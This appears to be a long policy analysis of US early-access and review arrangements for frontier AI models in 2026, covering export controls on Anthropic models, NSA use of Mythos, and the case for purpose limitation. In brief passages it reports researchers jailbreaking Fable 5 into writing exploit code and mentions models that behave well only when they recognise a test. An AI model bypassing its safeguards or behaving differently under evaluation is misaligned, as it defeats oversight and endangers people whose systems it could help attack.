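The administration changed its mind within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's account that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately and that the institute had regained access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).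 The public evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than the evidence for the original request, which officials on both sides had confirmed.

Butcher calls the September decision an order, but the other accounts describe a request. The difference mattered little in practice, because Anthropic had no legal duty to show its model to the British and had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with the US government. UK AISI had more money than CAISI and a longer public record of results, but it still lost access to an important model at a foreign government's request.

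### What Brussels has obtained

Unlike the two institutes, the EU's AI Office can demand documents and, under certain conditions, test a model without the developer's consent. Developers that signed the EU code of practice also send the office a safety report on each model with systemic risk around the time of release.

So far the office has publicly gone no further than requests for information and questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. There is no public sign that it has used its Article 92 power to test a model, or that it has received unreleased models, which UK AISI and CAISI regularly do.

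The office has probably obtained no more than it has announced, though it could have, since nothing requires it to publish evaluation results. Its powers were only a few months old, it was short of staff, and the Commission prefers to start with informal talks. The Act also mainly concerns models on the European market, so the office has a weaker claim to see a model before release than afterwards.

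The September dispute suggests that if the office did demand early access, a developer that had promised Washington it would hold a model back could face a European fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. The developer could probably avoid this conflict most easily by delaying the model's release in Europe.

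## The United States early-access framework and the dispute over licensing

The White House's demand for early access to new models grew out of a decision Anthropic made on its own. In April 2026, the company judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at breaking into computers for public release and gave it only to selected organisations. By the end of June, the US government had temporarily forced two of that model's successors off the market and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model. Officials describe the system they have built since then as voluntary, while critics on the left and the right describe it as licensing.

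### Who received Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break in), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders need more time than attackers to act on such flaws, because they have to write a fix and then wait for people to install it. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same ability soon, so it gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing.

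Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received the model. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more in June. 9to5Mac (2026) puts the planned total at around 200, in more than 15 countries, and cites a Financial Times report that the newcomers included Samsung and NATO.

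Government agencies got the model at different times. The NSA was already using it in April, according to an Axios report relayed by The American Bazaar, even though the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks and power plants, did not have it on April 21, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA got full access only around June 10 and still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The main civilian cyber defence agency therefore waited at least seven weeks longer than an intelligence agency. This delay is a fair argument for giving the government some say in who receives such a model early, although in this case parts of the government were also in dispute with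 the developer and lacked clear guidance.

### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after weeks of infighting among officials. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a new model. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The final order allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the change would let developers comply without delaying their releases.

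Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials set a threshold, and a model that exceeds it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn how its model scored.

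Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order does not specify how long the partners' early access lasts. A model could therefore spend a month with the government and several more weeks with selected companies before ordinary customers could use it. Sacks's claim that nothing needs to be delayed is true only if both stages overlap with work the developer would be doing anyway.

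The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A requirement on use could limit agencies to testing the models they receive, but the order does not set that limit.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer limits only what agencies can do under Section 3, not under other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves their existing legal powers. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue the government for violating this disclaimer.

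The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral summary for legislators, identifies weaknesses in the voluntary design. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give spies a better target.

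### The export controls of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was for a few Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter. Anthropic now needed an "individually-validated license" to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

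Lutnick did not explain in the letter what had prompted it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the action to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

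If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute about it, and the government has published no evidence of its own. The government's best argument is that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from Mythos. Three days after launch, officials had reason to wonder whether a bypass that worked for small tasks could be extended to dangerous ones. The administration also complains that Anthropic didn't take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

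Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases.

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change at any time. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.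 If CAISI did judge the old safeguards that strong, the shutdown is harder to justify, but its findings are known only through Anthropic.

The June 30 letter came with conditions, according to a Reuters account relayed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power for the tests.

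### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Its source said officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

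OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a group of partners. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says their participation had been "shared with the government", which leaves open whether officials could veto a partner. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls the partners "government-approved". In its announcement, OpenAI called the process a short-term step towards a wider release. It objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

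### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the order's deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials presented the framework to a larger group of companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that they did not intend to publish it. Most public information about it comes from unnamed people at or near those meetings, mainly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4.

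| Question | Executive order | Framework, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a secret threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Who is in charge? | The NSA director designates covered models | Officials from several parts of the administration review them |
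| What about open-weight models? | No mention | Outside the framework |
| Which version do developers submit? | The order doesn't specify | One as close as possible to the public release |
| How do reviewers protect the model? | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Government and developer select them together | Unknown, including whether foreign governments qualify |

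It isn't clear whose employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes them to be the developer's own staff. If that is correct, the framework would restrict how companies use a model internally during the review, which rules about public release usually don't cover. The restriction would still come late, because a company asked to submit a nearly finished model could have been using earlier versions for months. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

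The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the order's purpose. Testing before release matters more for an open model because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours. One argument for the exclusion is that officials can test published models without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Another is that the Chinese developers who release many of the strongest open models would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, so review would burden only their American competitors.

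Nolan found that some companies working with open weights still dislike being left out of the framework, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The September request to keep new models from British testers had made the second question urgent. The Information reported that the White House was still withholding key documents in November, and no public version had appeared by early December.

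Anthropic continues to restrict its Mythos models. Its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to the previous version, 5.1, as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. In April, a limit like that was clearly the company's choice. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can no longer easily tell how much of the limit is the company's choice and how much is the government's.

### Is it licensing in practice?

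*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the voluntary scheme is really a licence. Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so they count as one source. But the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion by June 26 in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The argument depends on three claims: developers can't escape the government's designation, they can't safely refuse access, and they have had to wait for approval before releasing models.

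Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said of designation, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order's text supports him, because it lets the NSA director decide which models are covered without the developer's consent. But the NSA would struggle to benchmark an unreleased model that it couldn't run, so a developer that refused access could probably delay the label until launch. The label has no legal effect of its own, since the order attaches no duty or penalty to it. It becomes a burden if customers or other agencies act on it, and the developer then can't contest the test because it can't see it.

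The claim about refusal relies on what happened to Anthropic, but Anthropic hadn't refused. It says it worked with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The shutdown followed a dispute over a jailbreak, so it shows that the government can remove a model from the market, but not that it punishes companies for staying out of the programme. Axios reports that OpenAI had been discussing the GPT-5.6 release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of a similar shutdown doesn't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation.

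The terms on which Fable returned are better evidence. Anthropic promised to cooperate on protocols for future models, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if the company broke its promises. Some of Anthropic's cooperation is therefore now backed by an explicit threat. Other developers know this, and most would probably be reluctant to tell the Commerce Department that they preferred not to participate.

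OpenAI clearly did wait to release GPT-5.6 widely. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch for June 26 but limited it at the government's request. The wider launch came only after the "green light" about two weeks later. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, Lutnick himself wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The administration argues that these models were exceptionally dangerous and that it had not yet finished its framework. Yet Axios's source, while defending the request to OpenAI, said, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," which sounds like a policy for every such model.

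Between June 12 and June 30, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were subject to licensing in the literal sense, because Lutnick's letter required a licence. For GPT-5.6 the government made a request, but the effect on the release was similar. Whether "licensing" describes the arrangement since August is less clear. No developer is publicly known to have declined to submit a covered model, so outsiders don't know what would happen to one that did. The largest developers probably feel unable to refuse, but this is an inference from two cases in a single summer.

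### Review, legal authority and secrecy

Critics who call the arrangement "licensing" often do so for different reasons. Some object to the government reviewing models at all, some to the lack of a proper legal basis, and some to the secrecy of the rules.

Few of the critics oppose review altogether. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a model. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, praises the benchmark as a foundation for mandatory review but criticizes the administration for leaving it voluntary. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had raised the idea of vetting models before release, as is done with new drugs.

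The serious objection to review is the delay. While reviewers are testing a capable model, defenders can't use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Chinese developers keep releasing their models. The export controls on Mythos 5 also cut off American allies who had been using it for cyber defence. These harms grow with the length of the review, so the change from 90 days to 30 is a sensible compromise. But they are a weak reason not to review a model that can find flaws in every major operating system faster than people can fix them.

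The complaint about legal authority is stronger, and it applies mainly to the June letter, which was compulsory and relied on export control law. A voluntary programme needs no licensing statute. Another essay in Just Security points out that the order cites no law that would support a compulsory permit, and predicts that courts would quickly stop one.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether that law applies. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. But one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, while his letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Fable's users also probably do not receive an export. The regulations treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's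 home country, but users receive answers to their prompts without seeing the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply is that selling a model's answers comes close to releasing the technology, because of distillation. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version customers run, but the regulations do not count giving a foreigner that version as this kind of export. The department's case is much stronger for any foreign employees who work directly with Anthropic's weights, since access to those probably is a release of technology. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so judges may never settle the question, and the government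 could try the same method again.

The complaint about secrecy would remain even if Congress granted the missing authority. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" decides what gets approved, according to PYMNTS. In June the Foundation for American Innovation argued that not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to win approval. The framework may have fixed that for participating companies, but Semafor reports that others may not volunteer for review because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

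A White House official defended the decision by saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark's questions, because developers could otherwise train their models to game them, but not for the procedure. The administration could keep the questions secret and still publish who makes each decision, how long a decision may take, how a developer can appeal and how officials choose trusted partners.

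The choice of partners may be the part of the framework that most needs to be public. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But partners can use a model weeks before their competitors can buy it. Without a published list of partners or criteria for choosing them, a company left out can't tell whether it failed a security check or lacked connections in the White House.

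## How defence and intelligence agencies can use audit access

The National Security Agency (NSA), which decides which models the US early-access scheme covers, protects American military networks and breaks into foreign ones. An agency with both jobs can do more with a new model than judge whether it is safe to release. Defence and intelligence agencies have four main uses for access to a frontier model, apart from public safety.

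| Use | What the agency wants to know | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting its own networks | What could an attacker with this model break into? | The model with few safeguards, run against the agency's own systems |
| Finding weaknesses in an adversary's networks | Could this model help the agency break in? | The same model, run against foreign networks or copies of their software |
| Judging how far rivals have advanced | How strong are foreign developers' models, and what will they be able to do next? | Test results for American and foreign models; intelligence on foreign companies |
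| Deciding whether to buy a model | Does it work reliably, and who controls it? | The version on sale, its documentation and the contract terms |

The first two uses need almost the same access, so an agency that has a model for defence can easily turn it to attack.

### One test, several uses

Suppose evaluators ask a model to find unreported flaws in 100 programs, and it finds one in each of 30. The developer learns that the model needs better safeguards. A defender can use the results to fix the flaws, and an attacker can use them to try to break in. An analyst who follows Chinese AI learns what a Chinese model of the same strength could do, and a purchasing officer learns that the model may be worth buying.

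The test produces a score and a list of flaws, which carry different risks. If the programs tested are in wide use, the list is valuable to an attacker until someone fixes the flaws. Evaluators can remove that risk by writing the programs themselves, since the flaws then exist nowhere else, but they learn less about how the model handles real software. The score is useful to an attacker either way.

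eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* gives a real example. The NSA reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software, compared it with the agency's other tools, and was impressed by its speed. Microsoft's products run on the Pentagon's computers and on those of many foreign governments. A flaw in them is a danger to the Pentagon and an opportunity against the foreign governments, and the NSA can choose whether to tell Microsoft.

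The people who would make that choice often work on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence. The NSA's cybersecurity directorate, for example, handles both, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

### What the NSA has done with Mythos

The best-documented case is the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos models. According to Axios, the NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools were a danger to the country.

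In August, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* relayed a New York Times report, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If the report is right, the NSA was pursuing the first two uses with the same family of models.

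The extent of the second use is less clear. Semafor wrote that the NSA was apparently using Mythos for offensive purposes. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that Anthropic's engineers were showing NSA officials how to use the model and build custom applications, but that it was not publicly known whether the model was used in live operations. Evaluating how well a model can find a weakness in a foreign network is different from breaking in, but the NSA would have little reason to do it if it had no interest in breaking in.

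US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, is more open about wanting AI for both attack and defence. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, is responsible for bringing AI into both kinds of operation, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Novotny said the command was building systems that let operators switch between models from any supplier. He also said that existing military rules cover the danger to hospitals and schools, and that the command would never release a tool without a human in control.

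In August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," and said the agency would take advantage of that access. This was the agency's broadest public statement on the subject. Defense One notes that Kosiba did not name the companies in talks with the NSA or the models it was using, or say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased model.

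"Access" could mean several things. Defense One's examples are using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government system, and receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. An agency that uses a model under contract is a customer, and the developer knows the agency will use it for its work and has agreed to the terms. An agency that receives an unreleased model for evaluation borrows it for a narrower purpose, and the model may lack safeguards that a customer would have to accept.

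The Mythos reports mostly describe an arrangement with a customer or partner. Anthropic gave the NSA the model, Anthropic engineers reportedly helped, and Defense One reports that the agency had negotiated exceptions with the company. The reported work against foreign networks goes beyond the defensive purpose that Anthropic advertised for Project Glasswing, but Anthropic seems to have known about it. The reports are good evidence that intelligence agencies want frontier models for both attack and defence, but they don't show that an agency has misused access it received for an audit, and no such case is publicly known.

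### Memorandum 11

Three days after signing the executive order on early access, President Trump signed a directive on how national security agencies should adopt AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing procedures so that their staff would no longer have weaker models than the public. They also had to start "joint AI data and model exchanges", through which several agencies can use the same models.

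The memorandum gives the NSA a role in testing too. The NSA's director and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by the same October deadline. Other clauses call for a test range and for joint red-team exercises with willing companies.

An NSA official who receives an unreleased model for testing therefore works for an agency that the president has ordered to get the best models to its staff quickly. The memorandum has no rule against using a test copy, or what a test reveals, in operations. However, it doesn't describe test copies as models to share, and the exchanges may be meant only for models that agencies have bought or built.

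*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticises Memorandum 11 for replacing a stricter policy. The Biden administration's version came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum rules for managing risk. Memorandum 11 has no such framework. It forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, though the law already prohibited the last of these.

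The White House's *Fact Sheet* argues that the old policy burdened agencies with ideological mandates and left the military dependent on single suppliers. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads personally accountable for respecting civil liberties. It also ordered a more detailed policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so there may be stricter limits that the public can't read.

### Judging rivals

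Memorandum 11 makes foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection, including the technology, its uses and the policies governing it. Congress had already asked the Pentagon for something similar in the 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets military policy. The act created a committee on the future of AI. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the committee's duties include studying how far adversaries have progressed with advanced AI, and its report is due by January 31, 2027.

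Access to American models can help with this work even though the subject is foreign. If Chinese developers are some months behind, testing an unreleased American model gives a rough forecast of what Chinese models will soon be able to do. Access may also help analysts recognise copies, because an imitation is easier to identify if you know the original well. The NSA warned on September 8 that companies based in China were distilling American frontier models, according to its *News & Highlights* (2026).

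The forecast requires little more than a score, which an agency could get from a civilian tester without holding the model itself. This makes the forecast the easiest of the four uses to separate from operations. The agency also has a reason to keep the score secret, since publishing it would help rivals estimate how far behind they are.

### Tests before purchase

The legal basis is clearest for testing models that the military may buy. Section 1533 of the 2026 act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing procedures, security, ethical principles and documentation of how developers built their models. It is due by June 1, 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess all its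 major AI systems by January 1, 2028.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and a failure or break-in would be serious. The definition excludes systems that the department uses solely for research or testing and has not deployed in operations. The NSA's reported experiments with Mythos could therefore fall outside the duty while they remain experiments.

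Section 1533 also requires the Pentagon to create procedures for using other agencies' assessments to meet its own requirements. A safety test by the Commerce Department's testing institute could then count towards a military purchase. This would save scarce evaluators from repeating work, and a general about to rely on a model should know if civilian testers found it deceptive. But a developer that provided its model for a safety test may not have expected the results to affect a sale. The clause does not give the Pentagon any right to the model itself.

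The act has separate provisions for intelligence agencies. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards that are proportionate to risk and cover performance, safety and lawfulness. The officer must also set standards for secure computers on which agencies can test models before acquiring them. Agencies can't use the section as authority to make a supplier alter a model to favour a viewpoint. Lawfare reports that another section requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the AI systems it uses.

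Cyber Command wants to choose models from anywhere, but one part of the act could prevent this. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not use AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran without a waiver. The defence secretary can grant one for evaluation and for some national security activities, such as counterterrorism. Congress has thus already distinguished testing a model from using it, although the same waiver can cover both.

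Agencies that buy models have a good claim to deep access. Apollo Research argues that governments need it to judge whether a model is reliable enough for high-stakes work, and suggests using the Pentagon's new framework to set the standard. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be a bad choice for a military network. Buying a model is also a more honest way for an agency to get access than running a safety test, because the developer knows from the start that the agency may use the model in its operations.

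### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers that want to limit how agencies use their models have one discouraging precedent. During contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which essentially shut it out of federal contracts.

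The courts have divided over the label. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel version made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

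The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander can't depend on a tool its supplier might switch off or alter during a battle, and that in a democracy elected officials and the law decide how the armed forces fight. But a company that knows its model's faults may reasonably refuse to sell it for work where a mistake could kill people or let a government watch its citizens. Buyers who dislike the terms can go to a competitor, and several were willing. According to the White House's fact sheet, eight AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks.

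Memorandum 11 turns the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Klare's description of this as a mandate to terminate any programme with unauthorised corporate conditions omits the requirement that the conduct be repeated.

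The main interruption on public record came from an export-control dispute between the Commerce Department and Anthropic. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute in June, according to Defense One.

The dispute concerned a product that the Pentagon wanted to use, and a rule limiting test access is easier to justify. If an agency has borrowed an unreleased model only to evaluate it, no soldier depends on it, so a testing-only clause would not conflict with the memorandum's concern about disabled tools. The memorandum even allows agencies to keep "test and evaluation arrangements" with a company whose other contracts they would have to end, under a waiver lasting up to a year. It evidently treats testing a company's models as separable from relying on them. Still, a developer asking for a testing-only clause would be negotiating with a government that punished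 Anthropic for proposing different limits.

### The December cryptographic findings

Testing an AI model can be very useful to an intelligence agency when it reveals flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

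The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They haven't named any algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

The NSA had issued the first public warning three days earlier. It urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the newer standards, and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other agencies also said in a statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the warning the same day.

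Some companies knew more than the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that "we were briefed on something" but could not give all the details. The NSA told the British government's cybersecurity agency about the discovery. The agency's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that it was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

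Anthropic had handled earlier findings more openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In late November, the company published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, after sharing it with the government and outside cryptographers. Secrecy was easier to justify for the December weaknesses because they affect algorithms that people rely on now, and publishing the methods before anyone could replace those algorithms would have helped attackers most.

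An intelligence agency could also exploit that secrecy. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and a weakness in widely used cryptography might help it read them until users switch to something stronger. There is no evidence that it has used these weaknesses this way, and it publicly advised replacing vulnerable systems quickly. But because the discovery dates are secret, outsiders can't tell how long the agency knew about the weaknesses before it gave that advice.

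The companies' own researchers made the discoveries, so no agency needed access to an unreleased model. The government received findings it could act on, and the companies kept control of the models. At least for this kind of risk, companies can warn the government early without giving an intelligence agency a copy of the model.

### The argument for purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is a rule that access granted for one purpose may not be used for another. Under this rule, the NSA could help test an unreleased model but could not use the model, or the flaws found in the test, to break into foreign networks.

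A spy could learn a lot from tests of hacking and cryptography, but very little from many others, such as tests of whether a model flatters its users. The rule could therefore be narrow.

The agencies also have a duty to use such knowledge. An official who learned of a way into a hostile state's missile network and did nothing with it would be failing at part of the job. Relying on officials' restraint is therefore unwise, even if all of them are honest.

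Developers and foreign governments would then have a reason to keep testers out. Developers sell their models in many countries, and some customers might go elsewhere if they believed American testers were collecting flaws in the software they use. A developer might respond by offering evaluators a weaker version or less time. Foreign governments might refuse to let American testers examine models built in their countries, or to share their own test results. Everyone who wanted to know whether the models were safe would learn less. Advocates conclude that the people who test models should be separate from the people who use them in operations.

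The claim about deterrence has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic kept working with the NSA while the press was reporting offensive uses of Mythos, and other developers are competing for military contracts. But those companies agreed to the work, or at least knew about it, and the argument is about uses they did not agree to. Governments do act as if early access has strategic value. In September, the White House asked for new models to be kept from British testers, although Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

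Critics of separation point out that intelligence agencies have much of the relevant expertise. The NSA employs specialists in breaking codes and computer systems, and some of what they know is classified. A civilian institute that excluded them would run weaker tests. This is a good reason to involve them, but they can help design and judge a test without taking the model back to their own agency.

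Early warning can also protect the public, as the December findings did. An agency that waits for a civilian institute to finish its work may learn of a danger too late, so a sensible rule would restrict only offensive use and let testers pass on any warning at once.

The most practical objection is that separation could delay fixes. A tester who finds a flaw in hospital software has to reach the company that wrote it, the hospitals that run it and perhaps the agency watching for attacks, and each approval takes time. Barriers between agencies already cause such delays, as the civilian cyber defence agency CISA found while it waited for Mythos Preview. The answer is again to leave defensive sharing unrestricted. This is difficult because the NSA directorate that would receive a defensive warning also collects intelligence, so someone has to decide what it may do with the warning after the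 fix is under way.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The history of weapons inspections in Iraq supports both sides of this argument. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid a great deal, including a biological weapons programme it did not admit until 1995. The inspectors had no intelligence service, so they borrowed experts from governments and a U-2 spy plane from the United States. They also began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how officials were moving and hiding material.

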